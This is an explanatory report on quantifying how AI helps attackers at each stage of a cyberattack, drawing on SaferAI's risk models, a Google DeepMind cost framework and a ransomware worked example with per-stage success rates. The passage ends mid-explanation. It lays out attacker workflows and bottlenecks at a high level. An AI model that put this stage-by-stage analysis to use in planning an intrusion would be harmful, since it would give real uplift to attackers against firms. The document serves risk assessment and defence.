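# How AI Helps Attackers at Each Stage of a Cyberattack

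## Dividing an attack into stages and choosing what to measure

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or to damage or disrupt it, without the owner's permission. Serious attacks take many steps. A gang that wants to extort a company has to choose a target, find a way into its network, work out where the important files are, then copy or encrypt them before anyone intervenes. AI systems can now support attackers at several points in this sequence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI research.

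How much AI helps an attacker varies from one step to the next. The same language model might write a convincing fake email in seconds, then fail to navigate the network that the email opened up. To estimate the overall effect, analysts therefore split the attack into stages, assess what AI changes at each one, and combine the results. The non-profit SaferAI did this for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues. They describe it as one of the first systematic attempts to quantify these risks.

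### Why a single score is not enough

AI developers usually measure hacking ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Many tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises from security competitions in which the solver has to find a piece of text (the "flag") hidden in a small, isolated system. The result is a percentage, which can easily be mistaken for a measure of danger.

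Success in these hacking challenges may not carry over to real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the challenges give the model an explicit goal, while a real attacker faces much more ambiguity. A model may also have seen the published solutions during training. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its own short hacking tasks cover only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks. Even a realistic test measures only what the AI can do, whereas the harm also depends on who is attacking, what they are attacking and how the AI's different abilities combine, which is why Murray and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

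Analysts want to know the *uplift*, which is the change AI makes to an attacker's results compared with the same attacker without useful AI. An AI that solves a task free software already handles provides almost no uplift, even if it scores well. Uplift also depends on the attacker, so an AI with a middling score could greatly improve a beginner's results without helping an intelligence agency at all.

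Analysts measure changes in risk against a *baseline*, which is the estimated risk when attackers have no AI, or none that helps them. Murray and colleagues assume that any AI in the baseline world could not solve even the easiest benchmark task they use.

The third idea is the *bottleneck*, a stage that takes a large share of the attacker's resources or often makes the attack fail. Help at a bottleneck changes the outcome much more than help at a stage that already took few resources and rarely failed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that bottlenecks can occur anywhere in an attack, so an analyst needs a description of the whole attack before looking for them.

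### Seven stages and fourteen tactics

The best-known description comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Its analysts Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the military term "kill chain", meaning the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Their kill chain for computer intrusions has seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker chooses a target and learns about it.
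2. **Weaponization.** The attacker prepares malicious software and packages it in a form that can reach the target, such as an ordinary-looking document.
3. **Delivery.** The attacker gets the package to the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. **Exploitation.** The attacker gets the code to run, by means of a software flaw or by fooling a user.
5. **Installation.** The attacker sets up a lasting foothold in the system.
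6. **Command and control.** The attacker opens a channel for directing the captured machine from outside.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker does what they came to do, which is usually to steal data but may be to alter or destroy it.

Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders, and their main point was that an attacker has to get through every stage, so one effective block anywhere stops the attack. Intruders with a brand-new exploit can still fail if they reuse tools at another stage that defenders recognise from an earlier attack. Even if AI helps an attacker greatly at one stage, the attack won't succeed if it still fails at the next.

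Analysts call everything an attacker does after first getting into a system *post-exploitation*. The kill chain puts nearly all of it into the seventh stage. This is an important lack of detail, because post-exploitation can be most of the work in a large network.

ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE began in 2013, is more detailed here. MITRE compiles it mainly from public reports of real incidents. It separates *tactics* (the attacker's goals) from *techniques* (the ways of reaching them). The version that SaferAI used has 14 tactics, which only roughly match the stages of the kill chain.

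| Kill chain stage | Nearest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | Resource Development (acquiring tools, accounts and infrastructure) |
| Delivery and exploitation | Initial Access (getting in), Execution (running code) |
| Installation | Persistence (keeping access) |
| Command and control | Command and Control |
| Actions on objectives | Discovery (learning what is on the network), Lateral Movement (reaching other machines), Collection (gathering data), Exfiltration (sending data out), Impact (encrypting, destroying or disrupting) |
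| No single stage | Privilege Escalation (gaining wider permissions), Defense Evasion (avoiding or disabling security measures), Credential Access (stealing passwords and other login details) |

The number changes as MITRE revises the catalogue. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which brought the total to 15, according to its *Updates* (2026).

Unlike the kill chain, ATT&CK has no fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an attacker's goals change during an operation, so tactics can occur in any order and some may never occur. A spy who copies documents and leaves, for example, never uses the Impact tactic. An intruder who gets into a receptionist's computer may look around, steal a password, move to a server and look around again there, so Discovery happens twice. Repetition also makes success harder to estimate because,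 as Murray and colleagues observe, a method of moving through a network that has worked once is more likely to work the next time.

### Measuring by cost

After dividing an attack into stages, an analyst has to decide what to measure at each one. One option is the money and effort each stage takes, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues chose in Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025). They argue that some stages have long taken so much money and effort that only well-resourced groups could carry out complex attacks, and that the main danger of AI in this field is a steep drop in both.

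They began with evidence of what attackers already do. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. In the early stages of an attack, attackers asked AI to help them research a target organisation's staff and infrastructure, read up on publicly reported vulnerabilities, and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. In the late stages, they used it to pick out sensitive documents from large stores of data and to automate the removal of data from email accounts they had already taken over. This is good evidence of what attackers want from AI, but weaker evidence of what they get from it, because attempts can fail. One source was Google's record of how known hacking groups used its Gemini model, and attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such record.

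From these attempts and from records of past incidents, Rodriguez and colleagues drew up seven typical attack chains:

- phishing, which tricks people with fake messages
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's link to its database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
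- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

They also distinguished two ways AI could help attackers. *Capability uplift* is an increase in skill, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, as when a novice becomes able to produce working malware. *Throughput uplift* is an increase in speed and scale, as when an experienced gang sends fake emails of the same quality to ten times as many companies.

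To find bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google examined 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds. They estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

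| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

The ranking of the top stages is probably more reliable than the percentages. The sample is small, the researchers chose the attacks for their exceptional impact, and one or two people from a single company estimated the cost of each. One case can change the averages substantially. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11.0%.

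How much an AI saves an attacker depends partly on its stage's share of the total cost. Suppose one stage accounts for 40% of an attack's cost and another for 5%. An AI that halves the cost of the first stage saves the attacker 20% of the total, while one that halves the cost of the second saves 2.5%. Even making the second stage free would save only 5%. The two AIs might look equally impressive if each were tested only on its own stage.

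Rodriguez and colleagues therefore aimed their tests at the bottlenecks. They gave 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the company Pattern Labs to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or repeated a generic strategy with small variations.

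The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges that involved staying hidden, 30% of those on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not make new kinds of attack possible. They also concluded that the field focused its testing on vulnerability exploitation and paid too little attention to reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. Their own test supports this second conclusion more strongly for evasion than for reconnaissance, where the argument relies more on what attackers were already using AI for.

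These scores no longer reflect what AI can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) recorded that by November 2025 the model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on a benchmark that grew out of the same framework. The method is still in use, and Google DeepMind estimated attack costs stage by stage in that report.

### Measuring by probability of success

The other answer is to ask how likely each stage is to work. If an attack needs *n* stages and fails when any one of them fails, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

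$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here each *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds, given that the attacker got through the ones before it. SaferAI's models multiply these probabilities, so doubling any one *p* doubles the attack's overall chance of success. Stages differ in how much room they have for improvement. Perfect AI help could multiply the overall chance by five at a stage that works 20% of the time, but can raise it by only about a twentieth at a stage that already works 95% of the time.

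Cost and probability of success can rank the stages of an attack differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every attempt costs an attacker $10,000 whether or not it succeeds. Preparing the tools accounts for $4,000 of that and always works. Moving from the first captured machine to the one the attacker wants costs $500 and works one time in five. Every other stage always works, so the attacker pays an average of $50,000 for each success. An AI that halves the cost of preparing the tools lowers that average to $40,000. An AI that raises the success rate of the move to two in five, without changing any costs, lowers it to $25,000. Ranking the stages by cost would put preparation far ahead of movement, while ranking them by probability would put movement first.

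Published work shows a similar split. The Google experts found the largest costs in weaponization and reconnaissance, before the attacker has touched the target. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which multiplies probabilities as described above, identifies the bottlenecks as lateral movement and exfiltration, which happen after the attacker is inside. The two works cover different attacks and both rely on judgement, so this is an illustration, not a controlled comparison.

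The gap also has a structural cause. Attackers reuse their tools, and Hutchins and colleagues argued that they must do so for intrusions to pay. Reuse can spread the cost of weaponization over many victims, but attackers still risk failing inside each victim's network. Murray and colleagues sometimes take preparation out of the probability calculation by setting Reconnaissance and Resource Development at 100%, reasoning that an attacker who fails at them never launches an attack. In such a model, an AI that makes preparation easier doesn't change the chance of success at those two stages, and much of its effect appears as a larger number of attacks.

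## Calculating the risk of an attack without AI

SaferAI's nine models go further than the chance that an attack succeeds. They also estimate how often attackers try and how much each success costs, which gives a yearly loss in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion to SaferAI's report on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

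1. Choose the attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers without useful AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose measures of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI of a given capability.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a total.

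The first three steps calculate the baseline, which is the risk of an attack without AI. Uplift is the change from that baseline, so a mistake in the baseline can distort every later result.

### Nine scenarios

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of their categories, far too many to model. SaferAI favoured attacks that were common in the past and dropped near-duplicates and implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. It kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

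SaferAI classifies attackers using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting AI systems from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, from OC1, the attempts of amateurs, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An OC1 operation takes several days and up to $1,000, while an OC3 operation takes about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The levels describe operations, so SaferAI calls a group OC3 if an OC3 operation is the most it could manage.

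| | Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
| 2 | OC2 | Data theft using purchased login details, then extortion | Smaller organisations that hold sensitive data |
| 3 | OC2 | Phishing for login details to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms |
| 4 | OC3 | Denial of service | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies |
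| 5 | OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
| 6 | OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| 7 | OC4 | Sabotage of industrial control systems | Smaller infrastructure, such as a regional electricity utility |
| 8 | OC4 | Sabotage of industrial control systems | Large infrastructure, such as a multi-state utility |
| 9 | OC5 | Espionage | Government, defence and communications |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ mainly in the size and defences of the victim, as do 7 and 8. SaferAI paired them to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets.

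Because SaferAI left out attacks that it expected AI to help very little, the average uplift across the nine is probably higher than for cybercrime as a whole. But it also favoured attacks with a track record, which leaves out new kinds that AI might make possible. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they are looking only about a year ahead and expect entirely new attacks to be a small part of the risk in that time.

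### Four risk factors

For each scenario, SaferAI estimates the yearly economic loss worldwide by multiplying four risk factors:

$$\text{Annual loss} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

*N* is the number of actors (individuals or groups) who carry out this kind of attack, and *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year. *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. *D* is the damage from each successful attack, in US dollars. *N* and *A* are separate because AI might draw in new attackers, which would raise *N*, or let existing ones work faster, which would raise *A*. Cost, which Google DeepMind used to find bottlenecks, mainly affects *A*, since it limits how many attempts an actor can afford.

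*P* is itself the product of one probability for each tactic the attack needs. For each scenario, SaferAI went through the 14 ATT&CK tactics and included only those where failure would end the attack. It also avoided counting the same failure twice.

In the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, these rules exclude three tactics. Persistence is useful but optional, because gangs now often finish within a day of breaking in. Credential Access overlaps with Privilege Escalation, since stealing an administrator's password is one way to gain wider permissions. Defense Evasion is essential, but it is already part of almost every other step. For example, if antivirus software catches the attacker's code, Execution fails, and counting that failure again under Defense Evasion would make the attack look harder than it is.

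This is also one of the models in which SaferAI set Reconnaissance and Resource Development at 100%. One search for vulnerable systems can serve hundreds of attacks, while the later steps happen separately for each victim. Good preparation can still raise the chance that a later step, such as Initial Access, succeeds.

SaferAI estimates the probability of success at each step given success at the previous one, then multiplies these probabilities. Considering only the previous step is enough as long as no attacker reaches a step without completing all the earlier ones.

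The word "given" matters because success at one step can make success at the next more likely. Suppose half of all firms have strong defences, which attackers beat 10% of the time at each step, and half have weak defences, which they beat 90% of the time. Across all firms, attackers pass the first step 50% of the time. Most of those who pass are inside a weakly defended firm, so their chance at the second step is 82%, and the chance of passing both steps is 41%. Using the 50% average for both steps would give only 25%. An expert who pictures an average firm at every step will therefore underestimate the attack's chance of success, and the relative error grows with the number of steps.

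SaferAI could have modeled attacks in more detail, for example with an attack tree, which is a diagram of the possible routes to an attacker's goal, often through one particular network. It rejected this approach because no single network could represent the variety of real ones, data at that level are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. More generally, Murray and colleagues point out that narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark, but they commit the analyst to particular routes, and real attackers may take one that nobody listed. An expert who is asked only whether a gang would get in can allow for all the routes at once.

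The method does allow some branching within a tactic. If an attacker can try two independent techniques, which work 50% and 40% of the time, the tactic fails only when both fail, so it works 70% of the time. If trying one rules out the other, the attacker has to choose one, and having a second option doesn't raise the odds this way. Even so, the broad steps make the experts' job hard, because they have to give a single probability for Lateral Movement that covers all of a gang's moves between machines.

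### A ransomware example

Scenario 5 involves a group of about ten criminals with around $1 million in resources. They are affiliates, who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator in return for a share of the ransoms. They attack firms with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million, which generally have basic security in place. The group gets in through a known flaw that the firm hasn't fixed. It then steals data and encrypts the firm's files, and demands payment both for restoring the files and for not publishing the data.

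SaferAI gave each step a most likely probability and a range meant to cover the true value 90% of the time.

| Step | Most likely | Range | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% | Attackers choose flaws that are likely to work, but some firms have extra protection |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | Security software may spot the attacker's code, but small firms often lack staff to respond |
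| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% | Many firms protect administrator accounts poorly |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | Exploring a network can look like normal use |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% | Internal barriers are rare, but some firms isolate their backups |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | Few small firms encrypt their data |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% | Few firms restrict outgoing traffic |
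| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | Few firms watch for data leaving the network |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% | The attacker has wide control by now, though some defences block mass encryption |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4%, or about one success in 16 attempts. SaferAI estimated that there are 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack does about $0.8 million of damage:

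$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

This amounts to 128 successful attacks a year, using only the most likely value of each input. SaferAI's final results come from a simulation that uses the full range of each input, because multiplying the most likely values doesn't generally give either the average or the most likely total.

### How reliable the inputs are

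Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet, so there is little data on how often each step works. The ranges are widest for the first three steps, where SaferAI relied heavily on judgement. *P* would be 0.1% if all nine probabilities were at the bottom of their ranges, and 43% if all were at the top. Neither extreme is likely, since all nine estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

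The number of groups also depends on several assumptions. SaferAI started with about 700 affiliates worldwide, assumed that 200 of them were ten-person groups, and assumed that 40% of those attack firms of this size, which left 80. It then assumed that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a flaw, which left about ten. The second 40% is especially doubtful. Other figures that SaferAI collected show data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those cases may involve no encryption. Using 80% instead would double the estimates of both the number of groups and the yearly loss. SaferAI's own range for the number of groups is 1 to 40.

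For the number of attempts, SaferAI chose 200 after making three estimates:

- **150, from the group's capacity.** An average attempt takes about five days of one person's work, so six members working full-time could make six attempts a week. SaferAI halved this because a small group would struggle to manage so many.
- **350, from past attacks.** Records suggested three or four successes per person per year. For ten people with a 10% success rate, that means about 350 attempts.
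- **400, from the income a group needs.** SaferAI assumed that members would want about one ransom a month to stay motivated, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that 30% of victims pay.

The last two estimates, 350 and 400, use a 10% success rate, but the model's figure is 6.4%. With 6.4%, the 350 becomes about 550 and the 400 becomes 625, both above 500, the top of SaferAI's range. Using 550 in the final calculation would raise the yearly loss from $102 million to about $280 million.

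The estimate of 350 attempts a year could also be too high. Most of the records behind it count successes per affiliate, and SaferAI elsewhere treats an affiliate as a whole group. Affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, averaged about three victims a year. If a ten-person group had only three successes a year, a 6.4% success rate would imply about 50 attempts. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from about 50 attempts a year to more than 600.

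The damage figure consists of $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs. For the ransom, SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. It calculated that average by multiplying a reported typical payment of $106,000 by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. The recovery costs come from a survey of firms about their most significant attack, so they may be too high for an ordinary attack.

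SaferAI compared its results with what criminals earn. In the model, each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to the roughly 3,000 people assumed to work as affiliates gives about $600 million, not far from the $813 million in worldwide ransom payments that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This suggests that the model's ransom income is about right, but it is much weaker evidence for the individual factors, because halving the success rate and doubling the attempts would leave the income unchanged. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage.

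A cybersecurity expert also reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert read carefully, but it does not show that the other nine were accurate. SaferAI also warns that seeing a finished model may bias reviewers towards its numbers.

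The baseline may also include help from AI, because some of the ransomware figures date from 2024 and 2025. By May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks SaferAI uses. If criminals were already getting useful help from AI, the baseline is too high and SaferAI will underestimate the uplift.

### When part of an attack fails

SaferAI assumes that each step either succeeds or fails, and that an attack fails unless every step succeeds. It simplified the model this way to limit the number of estimates and avoid more detail than the data could support. Real attacks can partly succeed. For example, a gang that steals data but fails to encrypt anything can still threaten to publish it. Ghost, one of SaferAI's real examples for this scenario, often steals little data and relies mostly on encryption.

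As a rough calculation, suppose a gang that has passed the other six steps can extort its victim with either stolen data or encrypted files. It has a 76.5% chance of collecting the data and getting it out, and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. If these are independent, at least one works 95% of the time, while both work 61% of the time. Counting either one as a success therefore raises the overall success rate from 6.4% to about 10%. The yearly loss might rise by less, because a partial attack may do less damage. SaferAI's damage figures probably already include some partial attacks, even though its success rate counts only complete ones.

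Some of the included steps may not be necessary. SaferAI explains that an attacker who fails at Discovery might overlook backups or important servers, which would weaken the attack without always ending it. Dropping Discovery would raise *P* only to 7.5%. A gang that fails at Lateral Movement and is stuck on its first machine might occasionally find enough there to extort the victim. Dropping Lateral Movement would have a larger effect, raising *P* to 9.8%.

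Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not listed every path to success, and for simplicity give the missing ones a probability of zero. Like the other simplifications, this makes the baseline success rate too low. It also overstates how much AI could raise that rate, because a lower starting probability can rise by a larger multiple.

### How much room the baseline leaves for AI

If AI made every step certain to work, *P* would rise from 6.4% to 100%, or about 15.6-fold. The practical limit in this model is lower because SaferAI, to save the experts' time, does not ask how AI would change steps that already work at least 85% of the time. This excludes Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Making the other five steps certain to work would raise *P* to 59%, about nine times the baseline. Making only Execution certain to work would double *P*, the largest increase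 from any single step.

The number of attacks has no such ceiling. SaferAI found plenty of potential victims, since there are tens of millions of small and medium firms and many are slow to fix known flaws. The main constraint on a group is skilled labour, especially for moving through networks and finding backups. An AI that did half of that work could let the group attack many more firms without improving its chances at any one of them. Help with Lateral Movement could therefore increase the number of attempts without changing the probability for Lateral Movement itself.

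Because Reconnaissance's probability of success is fixed at 100%, experts need to account for AI's help with it when they estimate the number of groups, the number of attempts or the later steps. If an analyst ranked tactics by how much AI raised their probability of success, Reconnaissance would score zero even if AI had made it much easier.

The four factors can also affect one another. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the success rate and the number of actors, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that attacks might become much more common once they were very profitable. The commenter also argued that asking experts directly about total damage would be more informative than multiplying factors.

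Based on SaferAI's own inputs, the first point seems serious. If a group costs $1.2 million a year to run, a rough figure that SaferAI considers plausible, and pays 20% of its ransoms to the operator, its yearly profit is about $0.5 million. If AI doubled the success rate and nothing else changed, ransom income would double but running costs would not, so profit, and with it the reward for joining in, would more than quadruple to about $2.2 million.

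One way to handle this is to estimate attackers' motivation separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, divides risk into capability, willingness and damage. Asking experts directly for total damage, as the commenter suggested, would also let them allow for such links, but it would hide their reasoning. Two experts who gave very different totals would not know whether they disagreed about the number of gangs, the success rate or the cost of recovery.

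## Estimating how AI changes each stage

Without useful AI, the ransomware gang in SaferAI's example succeeds in 6.4% of its attempts. To find the uplift, SaferAI estimates what that figure and the other risk factors would be if the gang had an AI of known ability. Nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate the link and used a language model where it couldn't get enough experts. Murray and colleagues describe the aim as being able to say that if an AI scores above a certain level on a benchmark, yearly damage will probably exceed a certain sum.

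The estimates assume that every attacker in a scenario uses the AI, that no safeguards interfere and that defenders do nothing new in response. All three assumptions raise the estimated risk.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions, which are unlike real attacks, or relied on a language model to grade the answers. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography and web security. BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people for reporting weaknesses in their software. SaferAI used the hardest version of the BountyBench tasks, in which the AI has to find the flaw itself.

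SaferAI then ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For Cybench, it used the time that the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has no such record, so SaferAI had a language model judge difficulty in four ways, merged the four rankings and compared part of the merged ranking with an expert's. Each estimator considered one task at a time and estimated what the risk factor would be if an AI could solve that task and every easier one.

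Each factor depends on only one benchmark. In the ransomware model, SaferAI tied Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, the number of groups and the number of attempts to BountyBench. It tied Lateral Movement, Impact, recovery costs, ransom size and the chance that the victim pays to Cybench.

Some of these pairings are weak. SaferAI found no good match for Lateral Movement and chose Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, the skill an AI would need to talk a victim into paying. SaferAI used Cybench here too, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt files, which might affect the negotiation. It concedes that the size of the ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

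The last step is to decide which task best represents a real AI, which is difficult because AIs don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result SaferAI had was for OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding tool running the o3 model, which found five flaws. They ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from the easiest task until the next one would have taken the total past 113:

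$$1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$$

SaferAI therefore treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the AI had solved only two of those, and gave it no direct credit for the three harder tasks it had solved. An AI that had solved only the tasks ranked 25th, 41st and 47th would have received the same rating. o3 also had three tries per task, which makes it look better than it was. But newer models had no published results on the benchmark, so SaferAI thinks it probably underestimated the best AI of the time.

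The Cybench rating is more robust, because two other ways of converting the score gave almost the same level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 tasks, and SaferAI assumed that these were the easiest ones. Together, the two ratings define the *late-2025 setting*, which represents the best AI of about October 2025. In the *saturated setting*, the AI can solve even the hardest task that SaferAI used from each benchmark.

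### What the experts argued

SaferAI ran a Delphi study, a structured survey in which experts estimate, discuss their reasons and estimate again. Murray and colleagues note that the nuclear power industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms.

That scenario has ten factors that AI might change. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts met online between the rounds to compare their reasoning.

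At Initial Access, the experts expected little help from an AI that could solve only the easy tasks. They expected the help to jump once the AI could solve harder tasks, then change little after that. The harder tasks involve exploiting real flaws, which is how this gang gets in, so some experts argued that an AI able to solve them could bring the chance of success close to 100%. They also pointed out that harder tasks aren't always more relevant. A task involving web servers might be a better guide to Initial Access than a harder task about something else.

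Opinions on Privilege Escalation varied more. Sceptics argued that once a gang is inside, success depends mostly on how the victim set up its systems, and that AI won't create openings unless it can discover new flaws. Others replied that most small firms set up their systems poorly, so an AI that explored them more thoroughly would find plenty of openings. It could also work faster, leaving less time for anyone to notice, though speed matters less against automated defences.

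Estimates also varied widely for Lateral Movement, partly because there are several ways to do it. An AI with modest technical skill might help a gang trick an employee, but exploiting further flaws would take a much more capable AI. Some experts doubted that AI would soon outperform skilled humans here. Others noted that the hardest Cybench tasks require long chains of trial and error, and that automating hours of such work would be a large advantage. But failed attempts can set off alarms, so the benefit might depend on the gang's skill.

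AI's effect on the chance that a victim pays was among the points experts disagreed about most. AI could find more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or write more persuasively for gangs working in a foreign language. But company policy often decides whether a firm pays, and professional negotiators may negotiate better than an AI. Many experts did not think they could judge this factor from a hacking benchmark. Some added that recent training methods can make an AI much better at technical work without making it a better writer, so a high score is weaker evidence of negotiating skill than it used to be.

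Some estimates contain apparent mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, seemingly without considering the baseline, and another gave the same value at all five levels of capability. Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were barely wider. In a group of nine, one person's errors can noticeably change the result.

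### Using a language model as the expert

A study like this takes weeks or months, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, so for the other eight scenarios SaferAI used *LLM estimators*, large language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five different experts: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. For each estimate, SaferAI prompted it to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, and reason about how an AI that could do the task would help the attacker. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score helps define the late-2025 setting, so the model was partly estimating its own usefulness to attackers.

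SaferAI also ran the LLM estimators on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine human experts. The LLMs' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of recovery, were up to 70% lower. Estimates of the uplift in total risk differed even more, sometimes by a factor of over ten, and the experts' estimates were always higher.

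Such a large gap can arise because the estimates are multiplied together. If five probabilities are each 6% too low, the overall chance of success is about 27% too low. If the number of attacker groups, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% too low, the true total is about 37 times the estimate. Two groups of estimators who agree closely on the individual attack steps may therefore still disagree widely on the total.

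The LLM estimators' written reasoning also differed from the human experts'. At Lateral Movement, where the human experts disagreed widely, the LLM estimators kept making the same argument, that AI cannot overcome a well-divided network however capable it is. They often took a high baseline to mean there was little room for improvement. The five simulated experts also varied less than the real ones, perhaps only because they were too similar to each other. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones.

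Nobody knows which group is more accurate. SaferAI suspects the LLM estimators' totals are too low, because they resemble those of its more cautious human experts. The comparison also covers only one scenario, so it is weak evidence of how the LLM estimators perform on phishing, sabotage or espionage.

### The ransomware example with AI

The table below continues the ransomware example, using the LLM estimators' most likely values for the five steps that SaferAI asked about. The other four steps stay at their baseline values.

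| Step | Baseline | Late-2025 setting | Share of gain | Saturated setting | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66.2% | 20% | 76.5% | 33% |
| Execution | 50% | 61.2% | 41% | 60.1% | 25% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76.0% | 17% | 82.3% | 22% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70.2% | 16% | 71.2% | 12% |
| Impact | 80% | 82.5% | 6% | 84.1% | 7% |
| **Whole attack** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | | **13.2%** | |

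This is a simplified calculation from the most likely values, not SaferAI's simulation. In the late-2025 setting, no step's chance of success rises by more than about 11 percentage points, but together the changes make the attack about 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

The shares come from logarithms. Because the steps multiply, what matters is the ratio between the new probability and the old one, and taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum that can be divided up:

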